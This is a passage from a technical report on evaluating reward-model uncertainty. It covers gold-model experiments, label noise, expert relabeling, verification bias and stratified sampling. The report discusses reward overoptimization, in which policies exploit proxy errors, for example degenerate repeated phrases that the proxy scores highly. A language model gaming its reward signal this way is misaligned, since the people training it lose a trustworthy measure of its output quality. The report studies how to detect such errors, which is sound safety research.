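5. Compute the proxies' uncertainty, for example the spread across an ensemble.
6. Compare the uncertainty with the distance from gold.

Step 4 is necessary because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every proxy score wouldn't change the proxy's loss. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting language model's outputs scored zero on average, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They then rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's probabilities on a validation set.

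A test of uncertainty must also correct for constants that vary by prompt. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a proxy's scores for that prompt doesn't change its loss. If these constants differ between members of an ensemble, the members' scores for a single answer will differ even when they rank all the answers to that prompt identically. The experimenter can remove this false disagreement by using the difference between each member's scores for two answers to the same prompt.

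A proxy's distance from the gold model can be measured in several ways. Suppose the gold model scores one answer 1 point above another, which gives that answer a 0.73 probability of being preferred, and the proxy scores it 3 points above, a probability of 0.95. A count of wrong choices records no error, because the proxy ranks the two answers correctly. The KL divergence between the two probabilities is 0.27. The signed difference, which suits a test of reward penalties, shows that the proxy overstates the lead by 2 points.

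The experimenter also has to decide which outputs to test. Under best-of-N sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the original language model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. For best-of-N the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

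Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's scores could not produce that fall. If the noise had the same variance as the gold score, picking answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the expected gold score, by half as much as the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to optimized outputs that no longer resemble the proxy's training data. A proxy's errors on ordinary outputs may therefore be a poor guide to its errors on optimized ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Among proxies that differed only in their random seed, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A test therefore needs both ordinary and optimized outputs, with separate results for each.

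### Deterministic, sampled and noisy labels

Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They also tried sampling the labels from the gold model's probabilities, but the results were noisier. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, also used the gold scores to label each preference.

Deterministic labels contain no aleatoric uncertainty. A proxy with enough data and capacity could learn which answer has the higher gold score in every pair, so any remaining uncertainty reflects something it has not learned, which makes these labels convenient for testing epistemic uncertainty. But a gold-score lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 3, and a proxy trained on such labels tends to give more extreme probabilities than the gold model does. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies for this reason. A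 single scaling factor corrects the average confidence but does not change the order of the score margins.

When labels are sampled from the gold model's scores, a response that leads by 1 point wins the comparison 73% of the time. The experimenter therefore knows how random each label is and can tell whether the proxy is uncertain because the responses are nearly tied or because it has learned too little. *RewardUQ* sets the goal that a model's probabilities and confidence bounds be calibrated against the true preference probabilities. A gold model lets the experimenter check this on individual pairs, which an ordinary dataset with one recorded choice per pair does not allow.

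Some experimenters deliberately add label errors. Coste and colleagues trained their proxies once on clean labels and once with 25% of the labels wrong, because human annotators typically agree with each other on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) sampled labels from the gold probabilities and then mislabeled 30% of the pairs at random. Random flips imitate how often people disagree, but not the errors that raters share when they lack knowledge.

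Flipped labels complicate the measurement of error. If the gold probability is p and the experimenter flips a share f of the labels, the probability in the data becomes

p′ = f + (1 − 2f)p.

With f at 0.25, a gold probability of 0.95 becomes 0.725, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. A proxy that learned these labels perfectly would have a KL divergence from gold of 0.17 on the first pair and zero on the second. The proxy would appear most wrong on the easiest comparisons, and an uncertainty signal that was correctly low there would appear to be failing. Measuring the proxy's divergence from p′ instead of p avoids this.

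Another approach is to add known noise to the training data. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) simulated noisy data and checked whether several methods' uncertainty reflected the noise. Its own method's uncertainty did, while two rival methods did poorly. This tests whether a model's uncertainty reflects randomness in its labels, which is different from testing whether it reflects the model's own mistakes.

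### The oracle test of 2022

Gleave and Irving ran the most direct test of this design to find out why uncertainty had not helped them choose which comparisons to label. In their earlier labeling experiment, the algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of 92,858 and asked for the human label on the one that seemed most informative. They tried choosing by small margin, by large ensemble variance, and by Thompson sampling, which picks an ensemble member at random and takes the item that member scores highest. None of the three did significantly better than random choice.

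That result could have come from poor uncertainty estimates, a poor rule for turning them into choices, or comparisons that were all about equally informative. Human labels could not show which explanation was right, because one label per pair doesn't reveal how far a model's probability is from the correct one.

Gleave and Irving therefore used their oracle's probabilities as the truth. They sampled labels from those probabilities for part of the data and trained new ensembles on them. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, and trained on its own random half of the data, with every comparison counted twice. They measured uncertainty as the variance across members in the predicted probability that the first summary is preferred, and error as the KL divergence from the oracle.

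The highest Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.36, with 42 members. Its square is 0.13, so uncertainty accounted for about 13% of the variation in the ranking of errors. With 3 members, the correlation was 0.25. If uncertainty and error followed a joint normal distribution, the more uncertain of two randomly chosen comparisons would have the larger error about 62% of the time with 42 members and 58% with 3, compared with 50% by chance.

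Larger reward models did modestly better. Training ensemble members on different samples of the data made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving concluded that poor uncertainty estimates largely explained the failure of their first experiment. They suggested that the small-margin rule also failed because it favors near ties, where a human label is nearly random and teaches the model little.

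They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar, because all of them started from one pretrained model. One remedy would be to pretrain several models separately. They also speculated, from the upward trend, that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough. This seems doubtful, because adding members won't reveal a mistake that all of them make. Much of the gain from 3 to 42 members could come from measuring the spread more precisely. A variance estimated from K normally distributed predictions has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100% for 3 members and 22% for 42, so there is not much precision left to gain.

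The oracle did not predict the human labelers' choices well. Reward models trained on all the human data agreed with labelers on only 61% to 65% of the Reddit test comparisons. Since these models were well calibrated, the average probability they gave to the summary they scored higher must have been about the same. A label sampled from such an oracle would favor the lower-scored summary more than a third of the time. The ensembles therefore learned from very noisy labels, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

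Weak models can also inflate the correlation. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026), which ranks uncertainty against cross-entropy loss, warns that when accuracy is very low, the loss varies widely between samples and can align spuriously with uncertainty. A gold experiment with tiny proxies runs the same risk and should report their accuracy next to the correlation.

The largest model in the oracle test had about 1.3 billion parameters, and the only task was summarization. The results are dated and cannot be assumed to hold for current reward models.

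### Later comparisons with a gold model

Several newer experiments resemble the oracle test without repeating it. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization* compared uncertainty with the gap between gold and proxy scores during PPO training of a language model. The gold models had 13 billion parameters and the proxies had 7 billion. Every ten steps, Zhang and colleagues saved the outputs and computed their gold score, proxy score and uncertainty.

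Their uncertainty signal requires only one reward model. Let e be the model's internal representation of an output at its last layer. The uncertainty is

U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the answers in the training data, λ is a small constant and b sets the scale. U is low when training covered many outputs with a similar representation. If λ is 1 and 99 training outputs of unit length all point in one direction, U is b/10 for a new output in that direction and b for one at right angles to it. The formula contains no labels, which affect U only by shaping the representation. U can therefore be low on a topic where raters labeled many pairs and got most of them wrong.

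U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened, on both the assistant dialogue dataset and the Reddit summary dataset. The spread in scores across three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, particularly on the summaries, and using five models did not help. A Gaussian process (a statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples) gave a false alarm on the summaries, where its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500 while the proxy and gold scores were still close.

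Zhang and colleagues plotted these results but gave no correlation coefficient. Training time is also a confound in the design. During PPO, outputs drift steadily away from the training data and the gap grows, so any number that rises with training time, even the step count, will correlate with the gap. A stricter analysis would compare outputs saved at the same step to see whether the uncertain ones are further from gold.

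A gold model could also test guarantees about the size of errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, with a chosen probability, the error is at most U plus a constant. In practice, they picked b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 according to how training went, so they did not set the scale of U from observed errors. Counting how often the real error exceeds the bound would show whether it holds. The same count would test the bound that *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* assumes.

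*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports the sharpest contrast between ordinary and unusual outputs. It trained two reward models on the same gold labels with different random seeds and used their disagreement as the uncertainty signal. Disagreement barely correlated with the gold score on ordinary outputs (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on outputs from a language model trained to provoke disagreement. Among those outputs, the ones with more disagreement tended to have lower gold scores.

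The gold score measures an output's quality, not the proxy's error. But the proxy scored the two sets of outputs similarly, so it had probably overrated the bad outputs in the second set. The second correlation may still be inflated, because outputs chosen for high disagreement probably cover a wider range of disagreement than ordinary ones, which by itself tends to raise a correlation. The search also misses any bad output that both reward models overrate by the same amount, and these confident errors are the most important ones to find in a safety test.

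*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) is more encouraging than the 2022 experiment about using uncertainty to choose what to label. It studied models that score each step of a solution, and found that two measures complement each other in choosing which steps to label. These are how close a prediction is to 50% and how much an ensemble disagrees. Better label selection is useful, but it is indirect evidence that uncertainty tracks error.

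### Higher gold scores as indirect evidence

Experimenters more often use the gold model to test whether using uncertainty estimates improves the final outputs. They subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the proxy's score, optimize a language model against the result, and check whether the gold score of its outputs rises.

| Study | Gold model | Proxies | Labels | Comparison of uncertainty with gold |
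|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, GPT-3 family | 3M to 3B, GPT-3 family | deterministic | none |
| Gleave and Irving | oracle, Gopher family | 117M to 1.3B, Gopher family | sampled | direct, by comparison |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B, LLaMA | 7M to 1.3B, Pythia | deterministic, with and without 25% errors | indirect |
| Yang and colleagues | 7B, LLaMA | 70M, Pythia | deterministic | indirect |
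| Zhang and colleagues | 13B, LLaMA and Vicuna | 7B, LLaMA | sampled, with 30% errors | direct, during PPO, and indirect |

(M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.)

Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in their seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score over single proxies by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy.

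Yang and colleagues used a Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as the center of a bell curve and uses the curve's width to calculate a variance for every score. As the number of answers per prompt rose to 12,500, the gold score under a single unpenalized proxy eventually fell. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or of its square root from the proxy's score gave considerably better results. They did not check whether the variance was high for the individual outputs that the proxy got wrong.

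These gains are real, but they may not come from knowing where the errors are. Averaging five proxies cancels some of their errors without using uncertainty. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-N runs with noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, answers chosen by the plain average beat those chosen by single proxies 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the variance penalty and 58.3% for the lowest score. Nearly all of the advantage on this measure came from averaging. The penalty seemed to matter more under PPO, where with the largest proxies the average won 56.2% of comparisons and the penalized score won 63.1%, each with a standard deviation of a little over 3 points. With noisy labels, the plain average also overoptimized in best-of-N sampling, while the variance penalty and the lowest score did not.

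An uncertainty penalty can also help by limiting how far optimization changes the language model. Optimization moves outputs away from the training data, and most uncertainty signals rise as that happens, so the penalty discourages drift whether or not it singles out the bad outputs. RLHF commonly penalizes drift directly, through the KL divergence from the starting model, and Gao and colleagues found that the effect of this on the gold score resembled stopping early. An experimenter could separate the two effects by shuffling the uncertainty values among outputs from the same training step or, for best-of-N, among the answers to each prompt. The average penalty would stay the same, so any remaining gain could not come from locating errors.

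An uncertainty penalty can raise the average gold score while missing most of the proxy's errors. Suppose best-of-N picks a badly overrated answer on 40 of 100 prompts, and the penalty changes the choice on 10 of them, always for the better. The average rises, but best-of-N still picks an overrated answer on the other 30 prompts, where the uncertainty is too low for the penalty to change the choice.

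In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on real human preferences, with GPT-4 and human annotators as judges. The method combines uncertainty with reference answers, which are examples of acceptable output that steer the training. On Reddit summaries, it won 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18%. Against a control that used PPO with the reference answers but no uncertainty, it won 55% and lost 39%. Most of the advantage on summaries therefore disappeared when both sides had the references, and the rest could be luck because the test used only 100 prompts. On the dialogue data, with 200 prompts, the method won 35.5% of comparisons with the same control and lost 25%.

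The choice of penalty strength can also distort the indirect test. Coste and colleagues reported their main best-of-N results at the strength that performed best on the gold score, which a developer with only human labels could not look up. This probably did little to inflate their result, because they also showed that most reasonable strengths worked well. The test can also make accurate uncertainty estimates look worse than they are, since an excessive penalty can block good outputs.

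### What the gold model can stand in for

The great advantage of a gold model is that it can label as many answers as a test needs. Coste and colleagues sampled 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring all 12.5 million took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. No panel of experts could grade that many, and the rare errors that optimization selects for appear only in very large samples.

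A gold model can also score text that nobody would think to put in a dataset. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a language model was asked for a company that gives back to its community. Prolonged training against a proxy had led it to answer with a long string of phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored this answer 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. A test of uncertainty needs cases like this, where the proxy's score is high but the output is plainly worthless.

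In this case anyone can see that the gold score is nearer the truth. But the gold model learned from human comparisons of more ordinary answers, so it is extrapolating when it scores strange text, and on subtler outputs it may be wrong without anyone noticing. If the experiment tests only whether a proxy's uncertainty tracks how far the proxy is from the function that produced its labels, the gold model is right by definition. When the result is supposed to be about good answers, however, the gold model's errors become errors in the reference labels. People could then check a sample of the outputs, especially the optimized ones.

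The gold and proxy reward models are often closely related. Gao et al. built both from GPT-3 models, and they caution that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings. A proxy that shares its pretraining with the gold model already represents many of the features that determine the gold scores, so it mainly has to learn how to weigh them. Its errors then come largely from limited data, and uncertainty methods handle that kind of error best. Human judgments may depend on features that neither model represents. Coste et al. and Yang et al. reduced the overlap by using a gold model from a different family than the proxies, though two families trained on similar text still have much in common.

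Coste and colleagues chose a gold model much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Some of a small proxy's errors therefore come from its limited capacity, and more labels won't remove them. Equally small proxies in an ensemble may share those errors, so the ensemble may show little disagreement about them.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two mismatches, one between the reward model and its labels and another between the raters' labels and what people actually want. Their example of the second is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball. The most serious limit of the gold design is that it measures only the first mismatch, because the same model supplies both the training labels and the truth.

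When the labels are deterministic, the rater label and the reference label are identical, so there are no rater errors to inherit. Random flips create rater errors but no pattern that a proxy could learn. If 250 of 1,000 labels are flipped and the proxy disagrees with gold on 20% of comparisons, it will match about 50 of the flipped labels. That is 20% of the flipped labels, the same as the proxy's overall rate of disagreement with gold, so it has repeated those errors by coincidence.

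Passing a gold experiment is therefore evidence that an uncertainty signal finds errors on questions the raters could judge correctly. It is not evidence about questions the raters got wrong, unless the experimenter adds a known bias to the gold labels or has a weaker model do the labeling. A failure is more informative, provided that the proxies were reasonably accurate and the labels not too noisy. There is little reason to trust a signal where the labels are wrong in a consistent direction if it misses errors caused by limited data even when the labels are right on average and the truth is known for every output.

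## Having experts relabel data from lay raters

Expert relabeling tests the case in which some training labels are wrong because the raters lacked knowledge, which never happens in a gold-model experiment. Laypeople label the comparisons that train the reward model, and specialists later judge comparisons it has not trained on.

### The procedure

1. Train the reward model, and every member of any ensemble, on lay labels only.
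2. Hold out other comparisons that have lay labels, and record the model's choice and uncertainty on each.
3. Draw a random sample from every level of uncertainty, and record each comparison's chance of selection.
4. Show experts the prompt and the two answers in random order. Hide the lay label, the model's scores and its uncertainty.
5. Have at least three experts judge each comparison independently and write down their reasons.
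6. Adjudicate the disagreements that evidence can settle.
7. Keep every annotator's original label, with an identifier for the annotator.

Researchers who reuse existing data often mix lay and expert labels. MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. *ResponseRank* trains on one of the four labels, chosen at random, and tests on the majority of all four. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) pools the labels on each comparison into a soft label. Neither paper set out to test competence beyond that of lay raters. Mixing the labels would undermine such a test, because the training data would include expert knowledge and the ground truth would include lay votes.

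Each comparison needs several experts because even a low expert error rate can cause many of the disagreements between lay and expert labels, and these would be miscounted as lay errors. Suppose laypeople are wrong on 9% of comparisons and a single expert is wrong on 5%, independently. The two labels differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.91 × 0.05 = 13% of comparisons. The expert is wrong in about a third of those. If three such experts vote, the majority is wrong on only 0.7% of comparisons, and expert mistakes cause only 7% of the disagreements. The gain disappears if the experts all make the same mistakes.

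Experts' written reasons are more useful than their confidence ratings, because an adjudicator can check a reason. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across 384 ratings, their confidence averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

Experts also need time and tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) had the same annotators curate three similar sets of preference data and trained a reward model on each. The model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol. Benchmark scores are an indirect measure of label quality, but the difference suggests that a second look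 without evidence adds little. However, in this kind of test, an expert who relies on an AI assistant may repeat mistakes that the reward model shares.

The identifiers in the last step let the experimenter study individual annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) used MultiPref's identifiers to estimate how reliable each of 227 people was, and found that most were reliable, with a tail of less reliable annotators. Such estimates can mislead when the pool mixes experts and lay raters. If reliability depends on agreement with other people, an expert who is right where the crowd is wrong will look unreliable.

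### Verification bias

Having experts check only the comparisons on which the model is unsure saves money, but it means they can never find a confident error. Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains that it arises when a test's result determines which patients get the definitive examination. Patients who test positive usually get it, but many who test negative do not, so the disease the test missed goes undetected.

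In the example used for the measures above, the model made 150 errors on 600 confident pairs and 140 on 400 unconfident ones. If physicians relabel only the unconfident pairs, they find only the 140 errors the signal flagged. The signal then seems to catch every error, although it catches 140 of 290, or 48%.

Relabeling a sample of the confident pairs helps only if the analysis accounts for the fraction sampled. Suppose the physicians also relabel 60 of the 600 confident pairs and find 15 errors. If every relabeled pair counts equally, the signal appears to catch 140 of 155 errors, or 90%. But each of the 60 pairs represents ten, so the 15 errors stand for 150, and the correct figure is again 48%. Equal counting also puts the share of correct judgments on which the model is confident at 15% instead of 63%.

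Real data show the same pattern. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) examined algorithms that flag patients from electronic health records. Reviewers checked every flagged patient but only a sample of the rest. An analysis that ignored this sampling put the share of true cases the algorithm caught 0.129 too high, and the share of non-cases it correctly left unflagged 0.381 too low. Accounting for the sampling removed almost all of the bias. According to *Nonparametric Estimation of ROC Surfaces Under Verification Bias* (2016), ROC curves estimated from verified patients alone are generally biased too, so AUROC needs the same correction.

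Some AI datasets select items this way for good practical reasons. *Counsel* (2026) had people check the work of AI judges that look for errors in the records of AI agents. These people reviewed only records in which a judge had flagged at least one error, because reading the others would have meant redoing the judge's whole job. The resulting data can show how often a flag is right, but they provide little information about how many errors the judges missed.

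Checking only the comparisons where the model and the lay label disagree has a different flaw, because it misses every mistake the model learned from its raters. One filter in Liu and colleagues' pipeline keeps a preference pair without further annotation if their best reward model agrees with its existing label. That saves a lot of work when curating millions of pairs for training, but in a test of uncertainty it would hide those mistakes. In the example, physicians would see the 220 pairs on which the model and raters differ and miss all 160 shared errors.

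The raters' own stated confidence is no better a guide to which labels need checking. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), people scored video clips of simulated agents and said how confident they were in each score. On a scale from 0 to 1, low-confidence scores were off by 0.27 on average, medium-confidence scores by 0.32, and high-confidence scores by 0.19, but the sample was too small to establish any of these differences.

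### Reweighting a stratified sample

A stratified sample divides the comparisons into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. The experimenter then weights each relabeled pair by the number of pairs it represents. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 comparisons and experts relabel 300 from each of three levels of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | Pairs in pool | Relabeled | Model errors found | Weight | Estimated errors in pool |
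|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 6,000 | 300 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| middle | 3,000 | 300 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| high | 1,000 | 300 | 120 | 3.3 | 400 |

Weighting lowers the model's estimated error rate from 23% (210 of 900 pairs) to 16% (1,600 of 10,000) and raises the share of its errors at low uncertainty from 14% to 38%. AUROC falls from 0.69 to 0.66. The unweighted figures make the model look less accurate than it is and its uncertainty look more useful than it is.

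In symbols, if stratum h contains N_h of the N pairs in the pool and experts find an error rate of p_h among the n_h they relabel, then

error rate = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

standard error = √( Σ (N_h / N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h ).

Here the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 2.5 points either way. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the low-uncertainty stratum, because each of its pairs has a large weight. Making n_h proportional to N_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)) gives the most precise overall estimate, and would assign about 464, 310 and 126 pairs to the three strata. More than half of the experts' effort would then go to comparisons on which the model is confident. The experimenter needs rough error rates from a pilot to calculate this allocation.

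Strata can also depend on how the lay raters voted. *Small but Mighty* (2020), which evaluated systems that split long sentences into shorter ones, grouped outputs by how many of three crowdworkers had called them correct. Its authors, acting as the experts, then rated a small sample from each group. When all three crowdworkers had called an output correct, the experts agreed more than about 80% of the time, so the crowd could still have been unanimously wrong on a fair number of outputs.

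Weighting works only if the experimenter randomly chooses which pairs in each stratum get an expert label. If physicians may skip questions they find hard, those questions drop out of the sample and weighting cannot restore them. In a stress test in the study of health-record algorithms, the truth influenced who got reviewed, and the correction no longer removed all of the bias. Experts should therefore answer every assigned question, but they may answer "cannot tell", and the experimenter should report those answers.

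### How many comparisons to relabel

Suppose experts reverse the lay verdict on 9% of comparisons, and the experimenter wants to estimate this rate within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample, the required size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.02² ≈ 787,

or about 790 comparisons.

The 790 comparisons are enough to estimate how often laypeople are wrong, but they contain only about 71 reversals, too few to test an uncertainty signal well. If the model is confident on half of those reversals, the margin of error on that share is almost 12 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 385 reversals, or about 4,300 comparisons.

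*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that judge answers about images, offered its expert annotators $250 an hour. At that rate, with three experts per comparison and ten minutes per judgment, 790 comparisons would cost about $99,000 and 4,300 would cost more than $500,000. Ties raise the cost further, because a comparison can't count as a reversal if the experts can't choose a winner.

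Oversampling comparisons that laypeople are likely to misjudge would be cheaper, if anyone could predict which those are. MultiPref doesn't support the guess that lay and expert verdicts differ mostly when two answers are close in quality. The verdicts differed on 48% of comparisons between closely matched language models and 51% of those between the most unequal ones.

### How often experts reverse lay verdicts

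The MultiPref figures come from *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint from August that compares the dataset's crowdworkers with its experts. On 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these comparisons. Their verdicts differed on 23.6%, including cases where one pair chose a winner and the other called a tie.

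The restriction to 2,885 comparisons matters because the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the full dataset. Two people who disagree have no majority, so any "expert verdict" on half the data depends on a rule for breaking ties. Jha tried several:

| Rule when two annotators in a pool disagree | Comparisons | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| leave the comparison out | 2,885 | 9.2% |
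| call it a tie | 10,461 | 2.5% |
| prefer B, then a tie, then A | 10,461 | 9.4% |
| prefer A, then a tie, then B | 10,461 | 16.8% |
| prefer A, then B, then a tie | 10,461 | 29.8% |

(A and B are the two answers being compared.)

The first two rows describe the same reversals. If every split counts as a tie, the winners can be opposite only when both crowdworkers chose one answer and both experts chose the other. This happened in about 265 comparisons, which is 9.2% of 2,885 and 2.5% of 10,461. The last rule produces many more reversals because it turns a split into a win for one answer. If one expert chooses A, the other chooses B, and both crowdworkers choose B, the rule treats A as the experts' choice and records a reversal, even though one expert agreed with the crowdworkers.

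Jha calls 9.2% a floor because unanimous comparisons are probably easier than the rest. That is plausible, but on the remaining comparisons at least one pool has no clear verdict, so it is hard to say what a reversal would mean. The figure is best read as the reversal rate among comparisons on which each pool was unanimous.

It is also not the rate at which crowdworkers are wrong. Suppose expertise made no difference, nobody chose a tie, and every annotator picked the better answer 82% of the time. Among comparisons on which both pools are unanimous, the share with opposite winners would be

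2 × 0.82² × 0.18² / (0.82² + 0.18²)² ≈ 9%.

Chance alone could therefore produce a figure like MultiPref's 9.2%. Jha also compares two relatively expert groups, the people who built the MT-Bench benchmark and the experts they recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The tasks and models differ from MultiPref's, but the result is another reason not to attribute all of the 9.2% to a gap in competence. A study can control for this by having new laypeople relabel the same comparisons under the same conditions as the experts. Expert reversals are evidence of superior knowledge only to the extent that they exceed the control group's.

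A smaller comparison, in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), found a rate of the same order. Two groups judged 209 pairs of answers on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. They agreed on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. Excluding ties, the figures were 77% and 6.5%. The "expert group" were highly educated staff with several rounds of annotation training, while the other annotators came from the general public, so the comparison measures the effect of annotation training at least as much as that of subject knowledge.

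Reversals can matter a great deal for a test of uncertainty even when they barely affect other results. MultiPref's six language models rank in the same order by crowd labels as by expert labels, because most reversals cancel out in the averages. But a test of uncertainty checks whether a reward model was uncertain about a particular comparison, so there is no average in which reversals can cancel out.

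An AI judge would be a cheaper source of reference labels, but it is unclear whether it would agree more with experts or with lay raters. Three open-weight models that Jha tested agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 4 to 7 percentage points on comparisons where the judge gave consistent answers. When he included the inconsistent answers, the gaps shrank, and for two of the judges they were no longer clearly different from zero. Yan and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4, which matched the trained staff on 64% of 85 pairs and the public on 44%. They had chosen the pairs mostly because the two human groups disagreed on them.

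### Whether reward models register disagreement

If reward models were less certain where annotators disagree, some lay errors might show up in their uncertainty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether they are less certain there, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. They treated a small score margin as a sign of uncertainty and measured how well it separated comparisons on which annotators strongly disagreed from those on which they agreed.

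Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. On MultiPref, AUROC ranged from 0.40 for a model with 70 billion parameters to 0.49 for one with 27 billion. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not help. The models' score margins were about as large for contested comparisons as for those with a clear winner.

A model that predicts a distribution of scores did better, with an AUROC of 0.615. It outputs a mean and a variance for each answer, and it is trained to match the shares of strong preferences, slight preferences and ties among the annotators. An answer that some people love and others hate can then get a middling mean and a high variance. The model has learned what this report calls aleatoric uncertainty.

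Detecting disagreement is still different from detecting error. Zhang and colleagues pooled the crowdworkers' and experts' labels, so a comparison on which both crowdworkers disagreed with both experts counted the same as one on which each side had one crowdworker and one expert. A model trained on the pooled labels could learn to flag lay mistakes because experts had contradicted them in the training data. A model trained only on labels from laypeople who share a mistake would have no such contradictions to learn from.

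A search of the preprint literature found no study that scores a reward model's uncertainty directly against expert relabels of lay data. In the closest work, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) reports how a model's accuracy varies with the amount of uncertainty the experimenter allows, and *RewardUQ* tests against the labels that come with preference datasets.

MultiPref already contains most of the data such a study would need. An experimenter could train reward models on only the crowdworkers' labels and test them on comparisons where the two experts agree. If the experimenter split the data into five parts and tested each part with a model trained on the other four, every comparison would get a prediction from a model that had not seen it. The test could then use all of the roughly 265 unanimous reversals, and a detection rate near one half would have a margin of error of about 6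 percentage points. Because each annotator also recorded a separate preference for truthfulness, the experimenter could repeat the analysis on that question, where expertise is most likely to matter. The test would be preliminary, because MultiPref has only two experts per comparison and no lay control group.

### When an expert label is truth

An expert label is a good stand-in for truth when the comparison depends on a fact that the expert's training covers. Any competent physician could settle the HealthTap question about emphysema from a textbook.

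Many preferences do not depend on facts. Zhang and colleagues examined by hand samples of comparisons on which annotators disagreed, and often assigned more than one cause to a disagreement. In MultiPref, the length of an answer played a part in 38% of cases and its format in 20%, while factual and similar errors played a part in 14%. In one comparison, the prompt was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. An expert's preference for the shorter answer is no more correct than a layperson's preference.

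Expertise can even be a disadvantage. Another user had overheard "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. A physicist may prefer the more technical answer, but a newcomer can better judge which answer is easier to understand. If the experimenter counts the physicist's choice as truth, a reward model that correctly predicts what helps the user will get a lower score. The instructions should therefore ask experts a narrow question, such as which answer contains the more serious factual error, rather than which answer they like better.

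Some disagreement among experts can also come from unclear instructions. After several pilots, *Multimodal RewardBench* told its annotators to focus on objective errors and improved the instructions in other ways. The share of unanimous judgments on whether an answer was correct then rose from 61% to 75%.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied disagreement that remained despite instructions. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors, after a 90-minute group practice session with the scales. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors. All of these values fall below 0.40, a common minimum for acceptable reliability.

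The lowest value was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a score of 2 out of 5. Interviews revealed that this psychiatrist gave high marks only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and recommended professional help. Disagreement was also larger for responses about suicide, one of the topics where a reliable reference matters most, than for those about attention deficit disorder.

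These figures probably overstate the problem for reward models, which learn from comparisons. If one psychiatrist scores every response a point lower than another does, the gap lowers the intraclass correlation, but the two still rank any pair of responses the same way. Comparisons would not help with the boundaries factor, because a rater who gives 92% of responses the same score would call about 85% of randomly chosen pairs a tie.

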